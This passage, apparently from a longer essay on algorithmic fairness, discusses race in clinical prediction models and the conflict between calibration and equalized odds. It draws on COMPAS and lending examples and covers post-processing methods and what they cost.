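The equations with race predict the lung function of healthy people more accurately, but they are not better at identifying illness. *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* found that Black people whose results were normal by the Black standard but abnormal by the white one had almost double the mortality of Black people with normal results by the white standard. Lower lung function is associated with worse health in any group, so this comparison alone can't settle where the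 cut-off should be. But the race-specific values were also no better at predicting breathlessness or death across the population. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* likewise found that they were no better at explaining breathlessness or signs of disease on chest scans.

In 2025, *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* followed patients over time at a single centre, looking at those whose classification changed under the race-neutral equation. Black patients who moved from normal to abnormal had a similar course of lung function to Black patients who were abnormal under both equations. White patients who moved from abnormal to normal resembled White patients who were normal under both. This supports the race-neutral classification, though one centre's patients may not be typical.

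If pollution or poor nutrition in childhood has lowered the lung function of many apparently healthy Black adults, an accurate racial norm includes that damage in what counts as normal. The race-specific equations may then predict lung function accurately but be the wrong standard for judging whether lungs are damaged, just as an accurate forecast of arrests is not a forecast of crime.

### When the attribute makes predictions worse

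The cases so far compare whole racial groups or the two sexes. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, looked at smaller groups, such as women over 60, and asked whether each one got better predictions when it disclosed its attributes. They thought that, at a minimum, no group should get worse predictions than it would from a generic model, which does not use the attributes, and no group should get better predictions by claiming to be a different group.

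One model screened 1,152 patients for sleep apnea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep. Adding sex and age reduced the error rate in the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%. The error rate fell most for women under 30, from 38.1% to 26.8%. But it rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60, and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30.

A simplified example from the paper shows how this can happen. Suppose 25 young men and 25 older women have a disease, while 24 young women and 27 older men do not. A generic model that labels everyone healthy makes 50 mistakes. The usual way to include sex and age is to add one fixed adjustment for being female and another for being young. No choice of adjustments fits all four groups, because being young would have to raise the risk for men and lower it for women. The best such model labels everyone sick except the older men. It makes only 24 mistakes,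 but all of them are on young women, whom the generic model always labeled correctly.

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested six clinical datasets. In at least four of them, the usual kind of model failed to meet their minimum requirement for at least one group, by a statistically significant margin. They then studied 2,066 critically ill patients with acute kidney injury, using sex and race to help predict who would die in intensive care. Including these attributes reduced the overall error rate by 1.4 percentage points. The error rate fell by 8.1 points for white men, but rose by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men in the "other" racial category. Men in that last group would have received better predictions if they had reported any other race.

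The test set had only about 400 patients across six groups, so these figures are rough. They still show why an improvement in overall accuracy does not justify using race for every group. Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend giving each group whichever predictor works best for it: the generic model, the model with group attributes, or a separate model trained only on that group. Separate models avoid the problem of fixed adjustments, but each has less data to learn from. In one of the six datasets, separate models raised the error rate for HIV-positive patients over 30 by about 10 points.

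Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, met the same difficulty with data on 4,230 patients in Southern California who had undergone surgery for colorectal cancer. They compared a model without race to one that included race and let its effect vary with cancer stage. Y = 1 means the cancer returned within three years, and the models flagged anyone whose predicted risk was above 5%. The table compares the models' error rates. A false negative is a missed recurrence.

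| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negatives, without race | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| False negatives, with race | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False positives, without race | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| False positives, with race | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |

With race included, the model missed fewer recurrences in each minority group but more among white patients. It also flagged many more minority patients whose cancer did not return, and the largest gap in false positive rates between groups grew from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points. Khor and colleagues chose a low threshold because they considered a missed recurrence far worse than an unnecessary test.

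Their figures only partly support their conclusion that including race improved predictions for minority patients. Including race improved calibration for Black patients. Without it, the model underestimated risk for those at high risk and overestimated it for those at low risk. But net benefit, which weighs the recurrences a model catches against its false alarms, rose slightly for Hispanic and Asian patients and fell slightly for Black and white patients. Many of the differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. For example, the false negative rate for Hispanic patients without race could plausibly have been anywhere from 6.0% to 18.6%.

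Khor and colleagues also tried two more flexible approaches, a model that let the effect of every feature vary with race and a separate model for each group. Both ranked patients less accurately overall than the model without race, and both were poorly calibrated for the Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander group, which had only 490 patients. So even when groups really differ, a hospital may not have enough data to use those differences.

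### Is race standing in for something else?

Critics object that race is a poor substitute for the biological or social facts that affect health. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*, which discusses algorithms at the Veterans Health Administration, argues that the race terms in lung test equations were not designed to measure structural racism or other causes of poor lung function, and that they measure them badly. Two people in the same racial category may have had very different childhoods, but the equation adjusts both results in the same way. Critics also worry that the adjustment makes a social difference look like a biological one. Khor and colleagues mention racial profiling as a further concern.

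*What is the general Welfare?* (2025), a paper on welfare economics, recounts how Manski and others question four arguments for leaving race out: that race is a social concept, that nobody has established that it causes the illness, that using it may worsen health inequities, and that using it offends many people. They reply to the first two that prediction within a population needs only a statistical association. If Black women in a population have more advanced breast cancer than otherwise similar white women, a model can use that fact even if nobody understands its cause.

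The reply is sound "within a population", but an association found in one population may not hold for people with a different history. The Black patients in the 2026 lung study included immigrants from Africa and the Caribbean as well as Black Americans whose families had lived in the United States for generations. Applying a single adjustment to all of them means assuming that these differences don't matter.

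*Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) measured how well other information could replace race in predicting lung function. In UK Biobank, a large British health database, adding race to a model that included height reduced the average error for Black people by 47.4%. The reduction fell to 42.6% once the model also included sitting height, to 40.3% with waist circumference, and to 24.8% with immigration status. For white people, adding race never reduced the error by more than 3%.

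In a US health survey, the corresponding reduction for Black people fell from 29.5% to 0.9% after the researchers added sitting height and waist circumference, then rose to 10.7% when they added immigration status. Race was evidently a proxy for body proportions that a clinic could measure with a tape. The British results suggest that it was also a proxy for things the researchers had not measured.

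These results support replacing race with better measurements where they exist, as cystatin C can do for kidney function, but not deleting race without a replacement. When race was removed from the breast cancer model and nothing was added, the model missed more cancers among Black women, the group with the highest rate of advanced disease.

Even an accurate use of race can harm a disadvantaged group when the decision depends on a prediction that reflects the disadvantage. Some models select people for lung cancer screening by how many years of life it would gain them. People with a shorter life expectancy would gain fewer years, so a group whose members die younger can lose access to screening. *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models for Lung Cancer* compared two remedies. The first refits the model without race. The second also calculates a minority patient's life expectancy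 as if the patient were white, and uses the higher figure. This second method deliberately departs from the most accurate forecast so that race never lowers a minority patient's predicted life expectancy.

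## Why the most accurate score fails equalized odds

A score that is calibrated within groups can satisfy equalized odds only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. The most accurate score, R*, is calibrated within groups, so it fails equalized odds whenever base rates differ and its predictions are imperfect.

### From accuracy to calibration

Take everyone in group a whose score is 0.84. Their records may vary widely, but by the definition of R*, 84% of the people with any one of those records repay. So 84% of the whole set repay. The same reasoning applies to group b and to every other score:

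Pr{Y = 1 | R* = r, A = a} = r, for every score r and every group a

*Classification* states the result for any group that the lender can identify from the data behind the score.

### From calibration to unequal errors

Kleinberg and colleagues proved the conflict by adding up scores. If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who repay. In group a of the invented table, 300 people score 0.9 and 100 score 0.3, which makes 300, and 300 people repay. Now let p be the group's base rate, y the average score of its repayers and x the average score of its defaulters. Then

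(1 − p)·x + p·y = p

which rearranges to

x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p)

The right-hand side is the odds of repayment in the group, which is 3 in group a and 1.5 in group b. In group a, repayers average 0.84 and defaulters 0.48, so the left-hand side is 0.48 / 0.16 = 3. In group b, the averages are 0.75 and 0.375, so it is 0.375 / 0.25 = 1.5. If repayers had the same average score in both groups, and defaulters did too, the left-hand sides would be equal, so the base rates would have to be equal. The one exception is a score that gives every repayer 1 and every defaulter 0, because the left-hand side is then 0/0 and does not constrain p.

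If a score satisfies equalized odds, repayers have the same distribution of scores in every group, and therefore the same average score, as do defaulters. So a calibrated score can't satisfy equalized odds when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it also applies to a judge's estimates.

A shorter proof in *Classification* uses conditional independence. Suppose a score is calibrated within groups and also satisfies equalized odds. Consider the chance that a person with score r and outcome y belongs to group a. Calibration means that, among people with the same score, the outcome gives no clue to the group, so this chance can't change with y. Equalized odds means that, among people with the same outcome, the score gives no clue to the group, so the chance can't change with r either. If every combination of score and outcome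 occurs, the chance must be the same for everyone. The outcome then gives no clue to the group at all, and the base rates are equal. With ⊥ for "is independent of", the proof reads:

A ⊥ Y | R and A ⊥ R | Y together imply A ⊥ (R, Y), and therefore A ⊥ Y

The proof requires every combination to occur, and a perfect score violates this because nobody with a high score defaults. Targets with more than two values allow less trivial exceptions. Benger and Ligett (2025), in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, give one that amounts to tossing three coins. One group's coins are fair, and the other's land heads a quarter of the time. Y is the exact sequence of heads and tails, and the score is the number of heads. In both groups, the sequence determines the score, and all sequences with the same score are equally likely. The score therefore meets both criteria, even though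 it often leaves the sequence uncertain and the groups differ in how often they produce each sequence. A target with only two values, such as repayment, allows no exception of this kind.

### The same conflict in decisions

The precision of a lender's decisions is the share of its borrowers who repay. It depends on the true positive rate (TPR), the false positive rate (FPR) and the base rate:

precision = TPR·p / (TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p))

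In odds, this is simply

odds that a borrower repays = p / (1 − p) × TPR / FPR

If both error rates are the same in two groups, the last fraction is the same too, so borrowers from the group with the higher base rate repay more often. Suppose a lender approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group. With base rates of 75% and 60%, the odds are 3 × 4 = 12 and 1.5 × 4 = 6, so 92.3% of borrowers repay in one group and 85.7% in the other. Conversely, a lender with equal precision in both groups must have unequal error rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved this by solving the formula for the false positive rate:

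FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR

This second result is about decisions with equal precision, while R* is guaranteed only to be calibrated, so a decision based on R* can still satisfy equalized odds at a particular threshold. Suppose the lender knows only whether an applicant's record is good or bad, and in both groups 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters have good records. R* is then 92.3% for a good record and 42.9% for a bad one in group a, and 85.7% and 27.3% in group b. With a threshold of 80%, the lender lends only to applicants with good records, so its error rates are equal across groups. With a threshold of 90%, it lends only to group a applicants with good records, so its error rates differ. Equalized odds for a score requires equal error rates at every threshold, so R* does not satisfy it.

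### Error rates in Scenario I

In Scenario I, a lender using R* requires applicants in group +1 to have a record above −1 and applicants in group −1 to have a record above +1. A lender using the corrected score, R̃, requires a record above zero from everyone. The table compares the two scores.

| | Group +1 | Group −1 |
|---|---|---|
| R*: repayers who get loans | 97.7% | 50% |
| R*: defaulters who get loans | 50% | 2.3% |
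| R*: borrowers who repay | 93.5% | 74.8% |
| R̃: repayers who get loans | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| R̃: defaulters who get loans | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| R̃: borrowers who repay | 97.5% | 41.8% |

Under R*, someone in group −1 who would repay has the same chance of a loan as someone in group +1 who would default. The lender is still equally accurate in both groups, making 80 mistakes per 1,000 people in each. In group +1, about 60 of these are loans to people who default and 20 are refusals of people who would repay. In group −1, the numbers are reversed.

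The corrected score equalizes the error rates, but more than half of the borrowers from group −1 now default. The lender could have foreseen this, because the new borrowers in that group have records between 0 and 1, and their chances of repaying range from 12% to 50%. The lender also turns away people in group +1 whose chances are between 50% and 88%.

R* doesn't have equal precision across the groups either, although it is perfectly calibrated and the lender uses the same 50% threshold for everyone. Hardt and colleagues point out that calibration doesn't determine how many people in each group have each score. Most borrowers in group +1 are far above the threshold, while those in group −1 tend to be close to it.

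### COMPAS and scores that ignore race

A lender can't avoid the conflict by ignoring group membership. Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that whoever assigns the scores sees a person's features but not their group. The bank in the invented table also sees only features. Its scores of 0.9 and 0.3 mean the same in both groups, so knowing the group would not improve them. Yet good borrowers in group b are less likely to get a loan, because more of them have the features that produce a low score.

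COMPAS shows this with real defendants, where Y = 1 means reoffending. The tool does not use race, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) reported large racial differences in its errors. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk. Its overall accuracy was similar for both groups, at 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, according to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016).

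Chouldechova examined ProPublica's data on 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race, and at the higher cut-offs its high-risk label was about equally precise for both groups. But both error rates differed by race across the range of cut-offs, including the stricter one that some of ProPublica's critics preferred. The recorded rate of reoffending was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants, so some gap in error rates was unavoidable. For example, if 61% of the people labeled high risk in each group reoffend, and the tool identifies 70% of each group's reoffenders, the formula gives false positive rates of 47% for Black defendants and 29% for white defendants.

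The base rates make some gap in error rates unavoidable, but they don't determine how it divides between false positives and false negatives, or whether it is acceptable. Northpointe emphasized what a judge can infer from a score. ProPublica replied that things look very different to defendants wrongly classified as future criminals.

ProPublica also made a weaker argument in its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, which compared likelihood ratios (here, the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate). The ratio was lower for Black defendants, and ProPublica inferred that white defendants labeled higher risk were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with the same label. This inference leaves out the base rates. From the rates above, the ratios are about 1.6 for Black defendants and 2.2 for white ones. Multiplying each ratio by that group's starting odds of reoffending,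 then converting the odds to a probability, gives about 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white ones. White defendants labeled higher risk were therefore slightly less likely to reoffend.

According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in assembling the data also raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affects base rates and precision, probably including those Chouldechova calculated, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates central to ProPublica's complaint.

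Whether unequal error rates harm people depends on what officials do with the label. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone labeled high risk a longer penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the groups' average penalties then differ by the extra penalty times the difference in false positive rates. If the label adds 12 months, ProPublica's figures imply that, among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants. If the label instead brings help with housing or drug treatment, the same errors give that help to a larger share of the Black defendants than of the white defendants.

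### Infra-marginality

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that we should expect accurate prediction to produce unequal error rates when groups have different distributions of risk. The problem with treating unequal error rates as a sign of bias is known as infra-marginality. The margin is the threshold, and how a lender treats people near it reveals the standard the lender applies. Error rates also include people far from the threshold, so they can differ between groups even when the standard is the same.

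A change in who applies can change a group's true and false positive rates. In the invented table, the bank approves 90% of group a's repayers and 30% of its defaulters. Suppose 400 more people from group a apply, all with a score of 0.3, of whom 120 would repay and 280 would default. The bank refuses them, as it refuses everyone with that score. Its true positive rate in group a falls to 64% and its false positive rate to 8%. Both rates were higher than group b's, which are 75% and 12.5%, and now both are lower. The bank has not changed its rule or its decision about any earlier applicant.

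The objection also applies to precision, which is another average over everyone above the threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore reject the measures both sides used in the COMPAS dispute. They would usually have decision makers estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using protected attributes where these help, and apply one threshold to everyone. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, a judge would detain people with at least a 50% chance of committing one. With different thresholds for different groups, the judge would detain some people while releasing others who are more dangerous.

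Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that a single threshold is best only if mistakes are equally harmful for everyone. Detention might do more harm in one community than in another, or lending to a poor community might bring benefits beyond the individual loan. They also warn that calibration alone offers little protection. Suppose half the people in a neighbourhood have strong records and a 95% chance of repaying, and the other half have a 45% chance. A bank that looks only at the neighbourhood gives everyone a score of 70% and, with a threshold of 80%, refuses them all. If this mix is the same for every race, the score is calibrated by race. But a bank could use it to refuse creditworthy people in a mostly minority neighbourhood, much as banks once did through redlining, which is now illegal. R* uses everything the bank knows, so it rules this out only where the bank has the individual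 records.

Defenders of error rates can accept that the rates don't reveal the lender's standard. In *Classification*, Barocas and colleagues say that the rates show who is harmed by misclassification, and that people worry most when already disadvantaged groups have higher error rates. If nobody can improve the predictions for such a group, they add, this raises the question of whether machine learning is a legitimate way to make the decision.

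Hardt and colleagues describe this effect as a "burden of uncertainty". Because the lender can't tell exactly who will repay, its decisions can differ more between groups than repayment does. In the invented table, repayment rates are 75% and 60%, but approval rates are 75% and 50%. In Scenario I, repayment rates are 88% and 12%, but approval rates under R* are 92% and 8%. A group with a lower repayment rate can therefore be refused more loans than its actual defaults would justify.

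Hardt and colleagues would have the lender bear this burden, but applicants would bear some of it too. For every 1,000 people in each group, switching from R* to the corrected score gives loans to about 40 more repayers in group −1 and 120 fewer in group +1. It also gives loans to about 120 more defaulters in group −1. Corbett-Davies and Goel observe that a default also harms the borrower, through fees, penalties and worse credit later.

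### Which cases are alike?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that both sides in this debate can appeal to the principle of treating like cases alike. Supporters of calibration consider two people alike if the evidence about them is equally strong, while supporters of equal error rates consider them alike if they go on to behave in the same way. In Scenario I, two repayers with a record of 0.5, one from group −1 and one from group +1, behave in the same way, but the lender has much better evidence that the one from group +1 will repay.

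The encyclopedia cites Hedden (2021), who argues that, of the statistical criteria he considers, only calibration within groups is necessary for fairness. Without it, the same score would be different evidence for members of different groups, which he regards as treating people differently because of their group. His main example divides people between two rooms, so that the history of real social groups plays no part. Critics object that this history is part of what makes a prediction fair or unfair.

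Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, also denies that fairness imposes conflicting requirements. He accepts the mathematics but argues that only predictive values belong to procedural fairness, the fairness of the method used to judge people. Predictive values are the shares of positive and of negative predictions that are correct. He thinks unequal error rates raise questions of distributive justice, such as whether a practice overburdens someone or worsens an unjust distribution of opportunities. He fears that if regulators accept both kinds of measure as tests of procedural fairness, companies will choose whichever suits them.

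Hinsch mainly argues that a decision maker can't use the false positive rate directly, because it applies to people already known to be negatives. To estimate the risk that a particular prediction is wrong, a bank should use all the evidence it has, including the prediction. In his example, an airline passenger who knows he isn't carrying a bomb can use the false positive rate to work out his risk of a false alarm, but the security staff don't know he is harmless and would calculate a different risk. Hinsch replies that people have no general duty to act on what others know about themselves. He adds that in many cases the person has no such extra knowledge, since a bank may be better than its customer at predicting whether the customer will repay.

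The argument explains what a bank should believe about an applicant, but an audit has a different purpose. ProPublica already knew which defendants had been rearrested and wanted to know how the tool had rated those who had not. R* also conflicts with Hinsch's criterion, which applies to decisions. In Scenario I, using the most accurate score with a single threshold results in 93.5% of borrowers repaying in one group and 74.8% in the other. Hinsch tolerates some difference, but this gap is large. R* does satisfy Hedden's criterion, which applies to scores.

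The encyclopedia also reports Hu's (2025) objection to Hedden. Everyone belongs to many groups, and unless a score is perfectly accurate, it can't be calibrated for all of them. Hu concludes that calibration between two chosen groups doesn't show that a score means the same thing for everyone. COMPAS, for example, is roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. R* avoids this problem for every group that the lender's data can identify, but not for groups that differ in ways the lender hasn't recorded. A supporter of calibration could require it only for groups that matter socially, but deciding which groups matter requires the kind of social judgment that Hedden's example of the two rooms leaves out.

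### Equal care and unequal mistakes

The encyclopedia also describes the view of Babic and Johnson King (2025), who argue that fairness requires caring equally about the members of each group. They treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence of unfairness. The error rates reported for COMPAS, combined with Chouldechova's base rates, give about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants and 0.8 among white defendants. A court that cared equally about both groups would at least have to explain why its errors more often overestimated the risk of Black defendants and underestimated the risk of white defendants.

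Base rates may be part of the explanation. Hellman (2020) considers this ratio only suggestive of unfairness, because it depends on how common the target is in each group as well as on how bad the decision maker considers each mistake. Scenario I supports her caution. The lender considers both mistakes equally bad and uses a 50% threshold for both groups, yet it makes three bad loans for every good borrower it refuses in group +1, and one bad loan for every three good borrowers it refuses in group −1.

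Lazar and Stone (2023) consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its owner could improve it for that group without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. Their concern is strongest when the lower accuracy results from past injustice, because using the model then reinforces that injustice. COMPAS would not fail this test on overall accuracy, which was slightly higher for Black defendants. Credit scores are more likely to fail it, since Hardt and colleagues found that the scores they studied were less predictive for minority groups than for white people. A lender might be able to fix that problem with better data, which would not remove a difference in base rates.

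Even a very accurate lender can leave disadvantaged people unable to show that they would repay a loan, because they lack the features that usually predict repayment. Grant (2023) calls this "evidentiary unfairness". Half the repayers in group −1 are in this position under R*. Their complaint is that being reliable helps them get a loan much less than it helps members of group +1, and they can make it even if the lender has made no error of reasoning.

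### How nearly a score can meet both criteria

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of the impossibility result. Their two balance conditions require the groups to have equal average scores among repayers and equal average scores among defaulters. A score can nearly satisfy calibration and both balance conditions only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Otherwise, a lender has to violate at least one of the criteria substantially, but it can choose how much of each to give up.

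Benger and Ligett mapped these choices by measuring departures from equalized odds and from sufficiency, a slightly weaker relative of calibration. The first measure is how strongly scores are associated with the group among people with the same outcome, and the second is how strongly outcomes are associated with the group among people with the same score. If the data already contain everything the group could add to the forecast, the best achievable combinations form a convex curve, along which improving one measure worsens the other. For a lender that starts from full sufficiency, the trade-off is most favorable at first, so a small loss of sufficiency can bring error rates much closer together. Each further equal step towards equalized odds requires at least as large a loss of sufficiency as the one before.

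A compromise in Scenario I would be to halve the weight of group membership and rank people by A/2 + X2. The share of repayers who get loans would then be 93.3% in group +1 and 69.1% in group −1, a gap half as large as under R*. The lender would make 96 mistakes per 1,000 people, compared with 80 under R* and 159 under the corrected score. But people with a score of zero would have a 73% chance of repaying in one group and a 27% chance in the other.

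Benger and Ligett use measures that average over the whole population, so a small group can fare badly without changing them much. Benger and Ligett also leave open how to compute the best compromises efficiently.

Their results are less encouraging for a lender that has removed the attribute. If the remaining data carry less information about the group than the outcome does, no score based on them can satisfy sufficiency. A lender that has only the financial record is in this position in Scenario I. Its score satisfies equalized odds, but no relabelling can make it calibrated within groups.

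## How equalized odds is imposed and what it costs

Hardt and colleagues showed that a lender can equalize error rates by keeping its trained score and changing only the step that turns scores into decisions. Computer scientists call this post-processing. The lender works out the new decision rule from the scores, groups and outcomes of past applicants. After that, it needs only each new applicant's score and group to apply the rule.

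### Finding the cheapest point under every curve

The lender starts by drawing a graph called an ROC curve for each group. Each point on the curve shows the results of one threshold, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical. A very high threshold gives the bottom left corner, where nobody gets a loan, and a very low one gives the top right, where everybody does. The more accurate the score, the closer the curve comes to the top left.

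Equalized odds requires every group to be at the same point on this graph. Within any one group, the lender can reach each point on the curve with a fixed threshold, and any point on a straight line between two points of the curve by choosing at random between their thresholds. It can therefore reach the whole region between the curve and the diagonal, where a lottery would do just as well as the score. The lender can satisfy equalized odds at any point in this region that lies under every group's curve. It picks the one with the lowest expected loss, given how bad it considers each kind of mistake.

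The bank in the invented table uses a score with only two values, so each group's curve consists of two straight lines that meet at the bank's current error rates. The two groups' curves cross where 78.9% of repayers and 26.3% of defaulters get loans. When a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, this crossing is also the cheapest point. The table shows how the bank gets there, with profit measured in units of the gain on one repaid loan.

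| | Single threshold | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Group a, score 0.9 | All get loans | 87.7% get loans, by lot |
| Group a, score 0.3 | None | None |
| Group b, score 0.9 | All get loans | All get loans |
| Group b, score 0.3 | None | 15.8% get loans, by lot |
| Repayers who get loans | 90% in a, 75% in b | 78.9% in both |
| Defaulters who get loans | 30% in a, 12.5% in b | 26.3% in both |
| Profit | 250 | 153 |

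About 33 good borrowers in group a lose their loans, and about 9 in group b gain one. The bank also makes about 22 more loans in group b that end in default.

Equal opportunity is easier to achieve than equalized odds because it only requires the groups to have the same true positive rate. If the score varies continuously, the lender can always equalize this rate with one fixed threshold for each group and no lottery.

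### Lotteries and group membership

Under the corrected rule, two members of group b with the same score can get different decisions purely by chance. Tang and Zhang (2022) proved in *Attainability and Optimality* that a rule without randomness can satisfy equalized odds only under restrictive conditions, even with unlimited data. In the invented table, the only non-random rules that satisfy it lend to everybody or to nobody. Tang and Zhang also proved that randomized rules can satisfy the criterion under mild assumptions, but they warn that deciding cases at random may do social harm.

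Some scores can satisfy equalized odds without a lottery. In Scenario I, a fixed threshold for each group is enough because the two groups' curves have the same shape. A lender using the most accurate score, R*, can require an 88% chance of repaying from applicants in group +1 and a 12% chance from those in group −1. This is the same as requiring a financial record above zero from everyone, as the corrected score does.

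In both examples the lender has to know each applicant's group when it decides. If the bank in the table treated everyone with the same score alike, it could equalize the true positive rates only by giving people who score 0.3 the same chance of a loan as people who score 0.9. The score would then play no part in the decision, and since lending at random loses money at these costs, the bank would stop lending.

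The correction therefore adds a second use of the protected attribute. R* uses group membership to estimate an applicant's chance of repaying, and post-processing uses it to set how high that chance must be for a loan. People who object to any decision that depends on race have reason to reject both uses, but those concerned mainly with the burden on good borrowers in a disadvantaged group could accept the second while rejecting the first. The law may also forbid group-specific thresholds.

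### Why R* and the group are enough

Hardt and colleagues proved that a lender who starts from R* doesn't need to look at the features again when correcting the score. A rule that used the whole file could not satisfy equalized odds with a lower expected loss.

Suppose the best possible rule that satisfies equalized odds uses everything in the file. The lender can imitate it using only R* and the applicant's group, A. For each new applicant, the lender draws at random the file of someone with the same R* and group and makes the decision that the best rule would make for that file. Among people with the same R* and group, the rest of the file doesn't help predict who will repay, because R* already contains that information. The imitation therefore approves the same share of repayers and the same share of defaulters in each group as the original, so its error rates and expected cost are identical.

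The argument works for any criterion that depends only on predictions, outcomes and groups, including equal opportunity and demographic parity. The imitation has the same totals as the original rule but may treat individuals differently. If the original rule lent to the members of group b who scored 0.3 and had steady jobs, the imitation would lend to the same number of members of that group with that score, but choose them at random.

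Real lenders only have an estimate of R*. Hardt and colleagues bound the loss this can add. Within each group and outcome, the share of people above a given threshold may differ between the estimate and R*, and d is the largest such difference at any threshold. If no mistake has a loss above 1, correcting the estimate to satisfy equalized odds gives an expected loss at most 2√2 × d higher than that of the best rule that satisfies equalized odds. This guarantee is fairly loose, since even a d of 0.02 allows 57 extra mistakes per 1,000 people when each mistake has a loss of 1.

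### When the starting score is poor

In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) showed how badly the method can fail with a different starting point. Srebro, one of the inventors of equalized odds, was among them. In a numerical version of their example, half of all applicants repay. The repayment rate is 95% in one group and 5% in the other, so group membership matches the outcome for 95% of people. The financial record is either good or bad, and it matches the outcome for 90% of people in each group.

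The most accurate yes-or-no rule approves everyone in the first group and refuses everyone in the second. It is right 95% of the time and never uses the record. If the lender then applies post-processing to these decisions, it can equalize the errors only by giving everyone the same chance of a loan, because the decisions depend only on the group. The resulting decisions are right half the time. A lender that used only the record would have satisfied equalized odds and been right 90% of the time.

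Post-processing would have worked if the lender had kept the probabilities R* instead of only the yes-or-no decisions. In the first group, R* is 99% for people with good records and 68% for people with bad ones. In the second, the figures are 32% and just under 1%. With a threshold of, say, 80% in the first group and 20% in the second, the lender would approve exactly the people with good records.

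A lender can lose the same information even if it trains a score. Woodworth and colleagues considered models restricted to a few features or to small weights, as is often necessary when training data is limited. Such a model relies on the strongest predictor, here the group, and leaves out the record. Correcting it afterwards for equalized odds again produces a rule no better than chance.

Woodworth and colleagues concluded that a lender should aim for equal error rates during training. They proposed training on half the data with a limit on the gap in error rates, then using the other half for post-processing to shrink the gap further. Tang and Zhang likewise proved that a classifier trained under the constraint with all the features does at least as well as one corrected afterwards. But Woodworth and colleagues argue that finding the best yes-or-no rule under the constraint is computationally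 intractable in general, so they also offer a looser version of equalized odds that a computer can handle.

No method can guarantee exactly equal error rates from a limited sample. If the data contain two people who repaid from one group and three from another, the approval rates can be 0, 1/2 or 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the second, so they match only if the lender approves all of these people or none. Lenders and auditors therefore have to accept a small gap. In the test that Woodworth and colleagues propose, halving the gap an auditor wants to detect quadruples the number of records needed. That number also doubles when the rarest combination of group and outcome is half as common, so small groups are the hardest to check.

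### What the criteria cost in the credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues used their 2003 sample of TransUnion credit scores to estimate how much profit a hypothetical lender would lose under each criterion. They counted a person as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. The lender broke even when 82% of its borrowers did not default, so it lost about 4.6 times as much on a bad loan as it earned on a good one. The table shows the share of the maximum profit the lender would keep under each criterion.

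| Rule | How the lender sets thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | For each race, the score at which 82% do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Same approval rate for non-defaulters of each race | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Same approval rates for non-defaulters and for defaulters of each race | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Same overall approval rate for each race | 69.8% |

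Using race raised this lender's maximum profit by only 0.7%. Equal opportunity cost it 7.2% of that maximum, and equalized odds cost it 19.8%. Demographic parity cost more than four times as much as equal opportunity.

The last two differ because the scores were less predictive for minority groups, which gave white people the highest ROC curve. Under equal opportunity, the lender approves the same share of good borrowers in each group. Because it can tell good white borrowers from bad ones more reliably, it approves a smaller share of white defaulters than of defaulters from other groups. Equalized odds forbids that difference, so the lender has to operate at a point under the lowest curve and predict for everyone as poorly as it does for the group it predicts worst. For white applicants, this means deliberately deciding less accurately than the scores allow.

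The choice of target may exaggerate these costs. Hardt and colleagues used default on any account as the target, partly because its higher rate makes the difference between equalized odds and equal opportunity easier to see; default on a new loan is much rarer at the same scores. They also calculated the profits from old records, and no lender had tried the rules on real applicants, who might have behaved differently.

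### Correcting errors without knowing the group

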